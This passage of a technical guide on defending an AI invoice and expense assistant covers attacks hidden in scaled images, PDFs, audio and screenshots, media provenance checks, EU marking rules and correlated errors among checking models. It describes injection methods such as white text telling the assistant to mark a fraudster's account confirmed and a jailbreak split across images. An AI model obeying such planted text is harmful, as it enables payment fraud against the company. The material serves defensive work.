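| ScaleGuard, attacker adapts to it | 42.5% | 15.0% |

ScaleGuard reads each picture at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects it if the smaller ones consistently contain text that the full-size one does not. It rejected none of 70 clean pictures, but with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 5 per cent. It also has to read every picture ten times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

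Limiting the size of uploaded images takes fewer resources. The attack rarely worked when images were reduced about twofold or less, so a company can set maximum upload dimensions that keep the reduction in that range. Zhao and colleagues always started from 512 pixels, so their results do not show whether a much larger image reduced by the same factor would be equally safe.

### PDF text that differs from the page

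A PDF stores the instructions for drawing a page separately from the information that software uses to extract its text. Liu and Jiang (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, found 25 ways to make the two disagree, in four groups:

- **Replaced text.** The page shows €4,900, but the file tells software to extract €9,400.
- **Hidden text.** The text is in the file but does not show on the page. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several ways of doing this, such as matching the background colour, covering the text with an image or placing it outside the displayed area.
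- **Changed order.** Software reads down the columns of a table when a person would read across, and so matches prices with the wrong items. Ordinary PDFs can have this problem by accident.
- **Ambiguous fonts.** The file lacks information about its characters, and different programs guess differently.

Liu and Jiang tested seven commercial AI services and found each vulnerable to between 12 and 21 of the 25 methods. The software that prepared the document mattered more than the model, and the same model could receive different text through a chat page than through a programming interface. One chat product seemed to resist the attacks in short files but became vulnerable with longer ones, apparently because it switched to extracting the embedded text. A team therefore has to test the exact route its documents take, including with long files.

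A filter for hidden text cannot catch the replaced €4,900, because nothing on the page is hidden. Rendering the page as an image and reading it with OCR removes the false figure, but OCR may misread a digit that the embedded text would have given exactly. Software can compare the OCR result with the embedded text and hold the invoice if they differ. It should compare only important details such as amounts and account numbers, since scanners often add embedded text with many small errors.

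A detector can also look for hidden instructions in the original file. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with hidden instructions. Their detector, which uses both the file's structure and its text, correctly classified 95.9 per cent of a balanced set of 1,946 files. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, missed most of the attacks. Thienpreecha and Subramanian caution that their results do not show how well the detector would work on real documents or new hiding methods.

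Rendering the page as an image removes hidden text whether or not a detector recognises it, so the detector's main use here is to alert staff. It has to examine the original file because the cleaned one no longer contains the hidden text.

### Sound and video

Some features turn a recording into a transcript, which software can screen like any other text. Others send the audio directly to a model, so there may be no text to screen. Creating a separate transcript to screen helps, but the model may respond to sounds that the transcript leaves out.

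Schneider summarises several measurements of attacks that use sound. Raina and colleagues found in 2024 that a specially made 0.64-second sound at the start of a recording made OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, return an empty transcript more than 97 per cent of the time. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested *AudioJailbreak*, which uses sound to get a model to ignore its safety rules, on ten audio models. It succeeded about 87 to 88 per cent of the time even when a loudspeaker played the sound across a room. Alexos and colleagues found that training models on such attacks made them more resistant, but attacks could still break every version tested.

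The attack on Whisper contains no instruction, so a check that looks for instructions won't detect it. If the company records its calls to suppliers, it can run a simple check that compares how long people spoke with the length of the transcript. A five-minute conversation with an empty transcript should go to a person for review.

Video adds a sampling problem similar to the one in image scaling. A ten-minute video at 25 frames per second has 15,000 frames, and a checker that looks at one frame per second inspects 600 of them. If the model's provider picks different frames, an instruction that appears for a fraction of a second can reach the model unchecked. The company should therefore send only the frames it inspected, with the transcript, although this loses events between those frames. The frames have to come from the whole video, because an attacker can leave the opening clean.

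Schneider found little research specific to video and no major public incident by early 2026. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, also identifies audio conversion as a processing step that attackers could exploit, so the rule about passing on the inspected version applies to audio too.

### Agents that read the screen

A computer-use agent takes screenshots and chooses where to click or type. It may take dozens of screenshots for one task, and each can contain text from strangers. The agent should not trust everything on the screen just because its own computer produced the image.

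In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed small patterned patches in screenshots seen by open computer-use agents. In 20.3 per cent of 600 cases, the attack succeeded all the way from the screenshot to the action on the computer. This is about five times the rate of harmful actions that Zhao and colleagues measured, but the two studies used different agents, tasks and definitions of success.

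Phone agents have the same weakness. *MIRAGE* (2026), a benchmark of realistic hostile content in phone apps, found all five agents it tested vulnerable across ten apps and eleven kinds of attack. Attacks that looked more realistic were no more likely to succeed, so a filter for odd-looking content would not reliably stop them. The researchers did not measure how often the agents made mistakes on screens without attacks, so some apparently successful attacks may have been ordinary errors.

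An attacker can target a web agent by controlling only part of a page. *MIRAGE* (2026), a different paper with the same name, does this through advertising slots and sections that merchants fill in themselves. The attacker's instructions may also be too faint for a person to notice. The browser maker Brave reported in 2025 that such instructions in screenshots affected Comet and other AI browsers, according to the references in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026).

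Software can blank out advertising before the agent sees the screen, but the agent may need information from other areas that outsiders control, such as product descriptions. It is safer to run the agent in a browser without saved passwords or payment details, and to require approval for each purchase or message. The invoice assistant does not need to operate a browser, since ordinary tools can fetch its invoices.

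### What text extraction misses

Extracting text is still worthwhile because readable text is an easy way to attack a model. In *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, Zhu (2025) found that placing text in a picture worked better against large models than calculating small pixel changes, and took little computing power. Such attacks also work in specialised fields. Schneider describes a 2025 study in which Clusmann and colleagues used 594 attacks on models reading medical images. The attacks could make every model tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, give harmful diagnostic answers.

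OCR can miss a message spread over several pictures. An attack called FigStep presents a forbidden request as a picture of text. According to Schneider, OpenAI responded with a detector that reads the text. The researchers then split the request over several small pictures, each harmless by itself, and the model put it together. Software that cuts a page into pieces should therefore screen the combined text as well as each piece.

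An image can give a model instructions without containing any words. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* shows a model treating pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe as a request to write a program that prints "hello world". A picture of a rubbish bin beside a document led to a command to delete a file. NVIDIA gives no success rates, but the examples show that OCR cannot catch every instruction. The company recommends checking the model's output and proposed actions instead.

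Small pixel changes can also carry information that a person cannot see. Schneider reports that Pathade tested this kind of attack on eight models in 2025, with success rates from about 14 per cent for commercial models to 37 per cent for open ones. Pathade estimated that combining JPEG compression, blurring and several detectors could reduce the attack's effectiveness by about three-quarters. Schneider recommends compression and blurring as a first step for images in general.

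Shrinking and recompressing images is meant to prevent misreading, but with invoices it may cause more errors than it prevents. Digits in a six-point font are about 17 pixels high when scanned at 300 dots per inch, and only about 6 pixels high if software reduces the scan to 100 dots per inch. JPEG compresses pictures in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a whole digit can then fit into one block, and heavy compression may remove the strokes that distinguish a 3 from an 8.

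When a scanned document is converted to a new file, the file should keep enough resolution for the smallest print and use a lossless format, which preserves every pixel. Stronger compression suits photographs in which small details do not matter. A team can measure the effect by running a few hundred old invoices through the pipeline and comparing the extracted amounts and account numbers with those a clerk entered. It should count errors in small print separately, since a low overall error rate could hide them.

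### One scanned invoice

Suppose a fraudster sends a one-page PDF in Keller Bau's name. The page shows a total of €4,900, the fraudster's account number, and the payment terms in six-point print. The file also contains an instruction in white text for the assistant to mark the account as confirmed.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Type | The first bytes identify a PDF, which is on the list |
| Limits | One A4 page, 2,480 × 3,508 pixels when drawn at 300 dots per inch, is within the limits |
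| Isolated decoding | A separate process draws the page, returns about 26 megabytes of pixels and shuts down |
| Stripping | Software drops the metadata and embedded text. The white line does not show against the white page, so the picture no longer contains it |
| Re-encoding | Software averages the page down to half its width and height and saves it without loss. The original goes into quarantine |
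| Extraction | OCR reads the supplier, total, account number and payment terms, all labelled untrusted. Software compares them with the embedded text in quarantine and finds an extra sentence there |
| Passing on | Software holds the invoice and shows the clerk the cleaned page and the extra sentence. If she releases it, the model receives that same page |

At half size, the six-point digits are about 9 pixels high. If the OCR confidence score for the payment terms is low, software can crop that part from the full-size page and run the same checks on the crop.

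If the fraudster had left out the white text, the invoice would have passed every step. Only the comparison with Keller Bau's record would have shown that the account number was wrong.

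## Checking where media came from and whether it is authentic

A supplier's record can expose a forged invoice, but some features rely on a picture, voice or video as the evidence. Insurers assess photos of damaged cars, and banks compare a face on video with an identity card. Suppose the company also lets its assistant handle staff expenses, and employees submit photos of their receipts. An image generator can produce a receipt for a dinner that never took place, and the file can still pass every check that it decodes safely and contains no embedded instructions.

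Software can check a media file for a signed record of its origin or a hidden watermark, or run a forgery detector on it. All three checks have to run on the quarantined original, because the cleaned copy may lack what they look for, and they have to run in an isolated process.

### Verifying a Content Credential

A Content Credential is a signed record of how someone made and edited a media file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the record a manifest. The manifest contains assertions, which are single statements such as "a camera took this picture" or "an editor cropped it". It also contains a claim that lists a hash of each assertion. The program or device that made the file signs the claim.

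Verification takes six steps:

1. **Find the manifest.** A file may have several, from different stages of editing, and software starts with the active one, which describes the current version. If there is none, the result is "absent".
2. **Check the signature.** Software tests the signature on the claim with the public key in the signer's certificate. The test fails if anyone has changed the claim since.
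3. **Check the certificate.** One authority issued the signer's certificate, and a higher one vouches for that authority. Software follows this chain to its root and looks for the root on a trust list, as imgkey's *C2PA Trust List*, an unofficial guide, explains. It also checks the time-stamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
4. **Check the assertions.** Software computes the hash of each one and compares it with the hash in the claim.
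5. **Check the content hash.** One assertion holds a hash of the picture or sound itself. If someone changed the total on a receipt after signing, the hashes differ.
6. **Read the recorded edits.** The manifest may name ingredients, which are earlier files that went into this one. Software validates their manifests too, then reads what each program recorded.

C2PA puts the signature before the hashes. This makes sense because anyone can write a matching hash into an unsigned claim.

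A valid credential proves that the holder of a certain key signed these claims about this exact file, but not that the claims are true or the scene was real. If an employee uses a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a forged receipt on a screen, the credential will be valid, and its claim that a camera took the picture will be true.

| Result | Possible explanation | What the expenses feature should do |
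|---|---|---|
| Valid, signer on the trust list | An honest photo, or a photo of a forgery | Read the edits, then check the purchase |
| Valid, unknown signer | A small software maker, or a fraudster's own certificate | Treat as absent |
| Content hash does not match | Tampering, or a program that compressed the picture but kept the old record | Ask for the original |
| Valid, records that AI generated the picture | A fake receipt, or a picture sent by mistake | Hold the claim |
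| Absent | Almost anything | Check the purchase |

A missing credential proves little because many cameras and programs do not add one, screenshots do not preserve it, and online platforms often remove it. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* notes that the EU's code of practice only encourages platforms to keep such metadata. A company that rejected every receipt without a credential would mostly reject genuine ones.

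Because a manifest can be stripped from a picture, some publishers also store a copy in a registry and either watermark the picture or record its fingerprint. Software can use the watermark or fingerprint to find the manifest again, although imgkey's *How Content Credentials Work* describes registry use as patchy. A fingerprint that still matches after compression may also match after someone changes one digit in the picture, so software that recovers a manifest should compare the picture with the publisher's original.

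### Watermarks

A watermark for AI-generated media is a pattern that people don't notice but software made for it can detect. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for pictures. An encoder adds the pattern to the finished picture, and a corresponding decoder looks for it. The method works with any image model because it doesn't change the generator. The pattern can also carry a small amount of data to help trace the picture's origin.

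The method works only if the generator's operator chooses to run the encoder. If a fraudster uses a model that adds no watermark, or changes the total with an ordinary photo editor, there is no watermark for the decoder to find. Finding no watermark is therefore not evidence that a receipt is genuine.

Finding a watermark is much more informative than not finding one, but it does not prove fraud. An employee may have used an AI tool to sharpen a dark photo of a real receipt, and the tool may have added the watermark. The decoder can also make mistakes, especially with damaged pictures. *SynthID-Image* treats deciding what counts as a detection, and when to abstain, as part of running the system. A feature should keep an "uncertain" result separate from "no watermark".

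### Forgery detectors outside the laboratory

A forgery detector works without any support from the generator. It is usually a model trained to tell genuine examples from synthetic ones, but it may learn differences that have nothing to do with forgery. For example, if all the genuine training pictures are JPEGs and the synthetic ones are not, a detector can score well by recognising JPEG compression. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites research that found such shortcuts in test datasets.

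*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images collected from social media and from users of a detection service. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the detectors' AUC fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images. Even a detector with a perfect score on the earlier benchmarks would have dropped to 0.50 for video, 0.52 for audio and 0.55 for images, which is little or no better than guessing.

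Commercial detectors did better than open ones but worse than forensic analysts. The best commercial detector classified 82 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 61 to 69 per cent for three open models retrained for the task. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) then reached 81 per cent with one of the same open approaches by tuning its settings better. Much of the gap between open and commercial detectors may therefore have been due to tuning.

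More recent reviews also report weak results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. It also cites one test in which leading detectors did little better than chance on images chosen because they fool people, and another in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors. The paper presents a rival detector, which creates some incentive to show that others are weak, but *VendorBench-100* reaches a similar view of the field.

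So an accuracy in the low eighties is a reasonable starting assumption for pictures from outside the laboratory. That estimate comes from pictures that circulated in 2024, and both generators and detectors have changed since. Receipts also differ from the faces and scenes in most tests. A company should therefore measure a detector on its own receipts, including some with a single altered digit.

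### Twenty forged receipts among 2,000

Suppose employees submit 2,000 receipts a month, of which 1 per cent, or 20, are forged. Suppose also that a detector is right 82 per cent of the time on both forged and genuine receipts. This is an assumption, because the benchmark's figure does not separate the two. The detector would flag 16 of the 20 forgeries, but also 356 of the 1,980 genuine receipts, so about one alarm in 23 would be correct. Even with 99 per cent accuracy, half the alarms would be false.

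Now suppose software also looks for each purchase in the company's card transactions. Say that 90 per cent of forged receipts have no matching payment, and neither do 10 per cent of genuine ones, because the employee paid in cash. If the two checks make their errors independently, their evidence combines by multiplication:

odds of forgery after = odds before × P(result 1 | forged) / P(result 1 | genuine) × P(result 2 | forged) / P(result 2 | genuine)

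For a flagged receipt with no payment, this is 1/99 × 0.82/0.18 × 0.90/0.10 ≈ 0.41, which is a probability of about 29 per cent. The four possible results are:

| Detector | Card payment | Receipts a month | Forged | Chance of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | None | 50 | 15 | 29% |
| Passed | None | 166 | 3 | 2% |
| Flagged | Found | 322 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Passed | Found | 1,462 | Fewer than 1 | 0.02% |

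Following up every receipt with no matching card payment would take 216 enquiries and find 18 of the 20 forgeries. Following up every receipt the detector flags would take 373 enquiries and find only 16. The card record is the better check, even though it involves no judgement about the picture. The detector is still useful for deciding which of the 216 receipts to look at first.

The rates for card payments are invented, and a company should replace them with its own. Independence may also fail, for instance if an employee who knows about the card check always claims to have paid in cash. Even in the first row, most receipts are genuine, so the clerk should ask for more evidence rather than accuse anyone.

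### Combining the signals

A feature that relies on media can follow this procedure:

1. **Write down what the file is supposed to prove.** For a receipt this might be "Anna paid €86 for a client dinner on 4 May".
2. **Look for a record that the sender cannot edit.** Software compares the date, amount and merchant with the card transaction. It also checks that nobody has already claimed for that payment, because a genuine receipt submitted twice will pass any test of authenticity.
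3. **Check the original for a credential and watermarks.** A sign of AI generation or tampering puts the claim on hold. A valid credential or a missing watermark should never release a claim that another check has put on hold.
4. **Use the detector to set the order of review.** A low score should not close a case, and a high one should not decide it.
5. **Confirm through another channel.** If the record is missing or contradicts the file, a person contacts someone who would know, using contact details that the company held before the file arrived.
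6. **Wait if nobody can confirm.** The feature takes no irreversible action in the meantime, however urgent the request sounds.

Low-value claims can stop after the second step if the record matches. A new bank account or a large payment always needs the fifth. The best evidence for that step depends on the feature:

| Feature | What a forgery might show | Evidence from another channel |
|---|---|---|
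| Identity check | A synthetic face on a video call | Signed data on the passport's chip, with a code sent to an address already on file or a visit in person |
| Insurance claim | Damage that never happened | Inspection by a repairer whom the insurer chooses |
| Expense receipt | A purchase that never happened | Card transaction, or the merchant's own record |
| Voice instruction | A cloned voice asking for a payment | A call to a number in the staff directory |

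Suppose the clerk gets a voice message, apparently from the finance director, asking her to pay €4,900 to a new account today. The clerk calls the director on the number in the staff directory, not the number the message came from, and asks the director to state the payee and the amount. If the clerk read them out instead, a busy director might say yes without checking them.

The call is good evidence because it uses the director's number from the directory, not because the voice sounds right. The check fails if a thief controls the director's phone or has planted a false number in the directory, as happened with Keller Bau's contact details. For large sums, a second person should approve the payment while signed in to the payment system. Such checks also delay legitimate requests, so they suit actions that the company cannot undo.

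### Marking duties in the EU

European law now requires many AI generators to leave the kinds of marks that these checks look for. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not legally binding, it divides the work between two groups:

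- **Providers**, who develop an AI system or have one developed and offer or use it under their own name, must put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. They must also make a means of detecting those marks available.
- **Deployers**, who use an AI system professionally, must visibly or audibly label deep fakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

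The European Union's 2026 Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed one date, giving providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking content. The extension does not cover the labelling of deep fakes. Nobody has to mark content from before 2 August retroactively, so unmarked synthetic pictures will remain in circulation for years.

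A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code generally requires both signed metadata, where the format allows it, and an imperceptible watermark. Detection tools must generally be free and must not retain the files that people submit, which matters when those files are receipts or identity cards. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detection work with other providers' systems. Until then, a company may have to query several detectors for one picture. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that about 190 companies and organisations, including Google, had signed by the end of July.

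Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The fines give commercial providers a good reason to comply, but they will do little to deter a fraudster who removes the marks or runs an open model on their own computer. The marking duty also does not cover forgeries made without AI.

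The duties can also apply to the company that builds the feature. The European Commission counts an organisation that develops a chatbot for its own use as a provider, and lists AI-generated summaries among the outputs that need marks. An amount extracted from an invoice does not need a mark, nor does a message that only another machine will read. Some internal business tools are exempt, but only if their output is strictly technical and stays inside the company. The assistant's emails to suppliers leave the company, so they probably need marks. The company may rely on its model provider's watermark for this, but remains responsible for showing that the watermark meets the legal requirements.

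## Using a second model to check the first

The receipt example assumed that the forgery detector and the card record make errors independently, which is plausible because the detector examines a picture and the card record comes from a bank. Two language models reading the same invoice have much more in common. How much a second model helps depends largely on how often both models are wrong on the same input.

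### Disagreement, judging and voting

A team can use extra models in three ways:

| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it costs | What the checking model should see | What it should not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models answer, and a disagreement goes to a person | Misreadings and inventions that differ between the models | Two full answers, plus a person's time for each disagreement | The same question and the original page | The first model's answer |
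| One model answers and another judges | Answers that the source does not support | One full answer and a short verdict, though the judge also has to read the source | The question, the answer and the original source | The first model's name and its argument for the answer |
| Several models vote | Mistakes that only a minority make | One full answer per voter | The same question and the original page | The other votes |

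Engineers compared the outputs of separately written programs long before language models existed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. Two programs controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe response to disagreement, and for a payment the equivalent is to hold it.

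A judge that checks answers needs the original page, because the first model's summary may leave out the line that contradicts its answer. Reading the page exposes the judge to any hostile text on it. A judge that checks actions can avoid most of that exposure by reading only the clerk's request and the proposed tool call. It cannot tell whether an amount is right, but it can flag a payment when the clerk asked for a summary.

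Voting produces an answer without involving a person, which suits tasks where mistakes do little harm. But a two-to-one vote hides that one model read the page differently, and for a payment, that disagreement is more useful than the majority's answer.

Extra models can run at the same time, but the user then waits for the slowest, as *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) points out. *ACAR* (2026) avoids calling every model for every question by first asking a fast model the same question three times. If all three answers match, the system uses a single model. If two match, it calls a small group of models, and if all three differ, it calls the full set.

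### How often both models are wrong

Let p and q be the two models' error rates, and r the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0. If the models have equal error rates and always fail together, r is 1. The chance that both are wrong on the same item is

P(both wrong) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If two models each misread 5 per cent of invoice amounts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of invoices. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5, both are wrong on about 2.6 per cent, about ten times as many.

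A comparison misses a joint error only if both models give the same wrong amount. Suppose they do so in 60 per cent of joint errors. For 1,000 invoices, the results are:

| Correlation r | Both models wrong | Same wrong amount, so nobody notices | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 96 |
| 0.38 | 21 | 12 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 16 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 41 | 24 | 35 |

At r = 0.5, about 16 of every 1,000 invoices pass with a wrong amount and about 58 go to review. The second model catches 34 of the first model's 50 errors. The other 24 reviews are of invoices that only the second model misread.

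As the models' errors become more correlated, the models disagree less often and trigger fewer reviews. A team that sees few disagreements might conclude that its models are accurate when they are making the same mistakes.

Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is. If the second model misreads only 1 per cent of invoices, both can be wrong on at most 1 per cent. But a company with a model that accurate should probably use it to read the invoices in the first place.

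### How strongly errors are correlated

Knight and Leveson's experiment is the classic test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

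The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. About half the faults found involved more than one program. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

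Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small problem and used mostly inexperienced programmers. They concluded that writing several versions may improve reliability less than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail.

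Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with an expected 13 per cent.

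Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A team that chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes.

#### A measure of similarity

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement says little about their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

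κₚ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would pick the same option if each chose according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give the correct option, and every question has n options, it equals

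a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on about 65 per cent of them (0.64 + 0.04/3). If they agree on 80 per cent, κₚ is about 0.42. κₚ is 0 when the models agree no more than independent models would, and its maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine models as judges. The judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family scored a small Qwen model at 71 per cent and a larger Llama model from Meta at 67 per cent. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

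They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but measurements from 2026 still show strong correlations.

#### Measurements from 2026

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the r in the formula above. Among 15 models from nine companies, r averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier questions and 0.38 on a harder set. On average, r was only slightly lower for models from different companies than for models from the same company (0.46 against 0.53 on the easier questions, and 0.38 against 0.40 on the harder ones). The example's r of 0.5 is therefore only slightly pessimistic.

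Chen also found that when models answered 79 science questions by multiple choice, at least one model was right on every question, but when they had to write their own answers, there were ten questions that no model got right. Reading an amount from an invoice is more like writing an answer, because the model has no list of options to choose from.

Correlation also reduces the value of a panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. For k judges with an average correlation r̄, the effective number is

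k / (1 + (k − 1)r̄)

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. Even when all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong on 29 of 319 items. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and many items were chosen because people disagree on them. Reading a clearly printed total is less ambiguous, so unanimous answers should be more reliable there.

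*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a somewhat better figure, with ten judges worth 3.51 independent ones, but the judges still shared errors when it varied the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

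A team could instead choose models whose errors are less alike. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compressed the raw answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts. Two models share patterns of expression if their answers compress much better together than separately. After correcting for how often each character appears, this measure helped predict which pairs would fail together on unrelated tests. Average excess agreement on errors was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no relationship with shared failure. The compression measure is only a rough guide, and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

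### Why different models share mistakes

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so all of them can learn a misconception that is common on the web. Some models are also built from the same earlier model. Kim and colleagues found that a Llama text model and a Llama model for images, which was built on a related text model, chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time when both were wrong. A company may not know that two models are related, because products with different names can share a base model, or one can be trained on the other's output.

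Models can also make the same error because they receive the same faulty input, and choosing different models does not prevent this. If software extracts the text of an invoice and reads €4,900 as €9,400, every model that receives that text will report the wrong amount. If retrieval returns a forged letter containing a false account number, every model that relies on the letter can repeat that number.

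Chen gives a simple formula for such common causes. Suppose a fraction c of items makes every model fail, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability e. Then

P(all wrong) = c + (1 − c)eᵐ

If 1 per cent of invoices are forged or unreadable and e is 4 per cent, one model is wrong on about 5 per cent of invoices. Two models are both wrong on 1.16 per cent, three are all wrong on 1.01 per cent, and adding more models cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent.

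The two models should get their information by separate routes where possible. For example, one can read the text extracted from a page and the other an image of the same page. This protects against extraction errors, but not against a forged page.

#### Attacks that work on both models

These correlations come from ordinary test questions, so they do not measure how often an attack on one model also works on another. Many attacks probably do, because most prompt injections are written in ordinary language, which developers train all assistant models to follow. For example, the pictures in which Zhao and colleagues hid words in textures fooled models from several companies.

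An attacker can also search for an attack that works on both models. Suppose 10 per cent of wordings succeed against each model, independently. Then 1 per cent will succeed against both, so an attacker who can try 500 wordings on the same commercial models will find about five that work, and needs to send the company only one of them.

An attacker who alters pixels can practise on an open model and hope that the company's models process pictures in a similar way. A team should assume that an attack that works on its first model will also work on the second until its own tests show otherwise. A judge model, like a detector, should be able to hold a payment but never release one.

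### What a different model adds

The fairest test of mixing models compares a mixed group with one model answering the same question several times, since extra attempts alone can improve results. Chen made this comparison with six models of similar accuracy. Groups of three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points, and won in all 60 splits of the data. The mixed models' errors were also less correlated, at 0.42 compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. Both sides gave the same number of answers, but the models' prices differed. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

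For voting to help, the models have to be about equally good. Chen formed every possible group of three from the 15 models. On the harder questions, voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *X-Coder* (2026) changed only which models voted on a fixed set of 500 programming tasks, and found that mixing model families reduced shared errors without eliminating them. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) could not establish a benefit from pooling votes across models on geometry problems. With nine votes on each side, the difference was between −1.3 and +3.5 points. *PACE* (2026) reviewed an experiment in which two models debated. The mixed pair beat the better single model in three of the four debate formats and lost in the fourth. The experiment had no baseline of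 equal cost.

The evidence is stronger for having one model judge another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In a hypothetical case, the first model is right 80 per cent of the time, and a judge accepts 95 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Of 100 answers, the judge accepts 76 right ones and 6 wrong ones, so 93 per cent of accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the judge tends to miss the same errors as the first model and accepts 70 per cent of the wrong answers, the gain is only 4 points.

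Using a judge model from a different family produced larger gains than using one from the same family, and models gained least from judging their own answers. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. The gains were largest on mathematics and logic, so they may be smaller for questions about a contract.

Asking the same model again is becoming a weaker check. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, using nearly 75,000 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers from the same model were more likely to match with reasoning on. The *ACAR* rule, which calls no other model when three answers match, will therefore miss many of these errors. Having a model criticise its own work does not seem a good alternative. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026),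 which tested two small models, none of the self-criticism methods beat asking repeatedly at the same cost.

Disagreement between different models can reveal errors that nobody was looking for. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used models to translate software. The team tried a second model only because it was cheaper. That model disagreed with the first on one piece of code, which led the team to discover that a translation it had already accepted was wrong. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking, and agreement as only weak evidence that the answer is correct.

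#### Microsoft's code scanner

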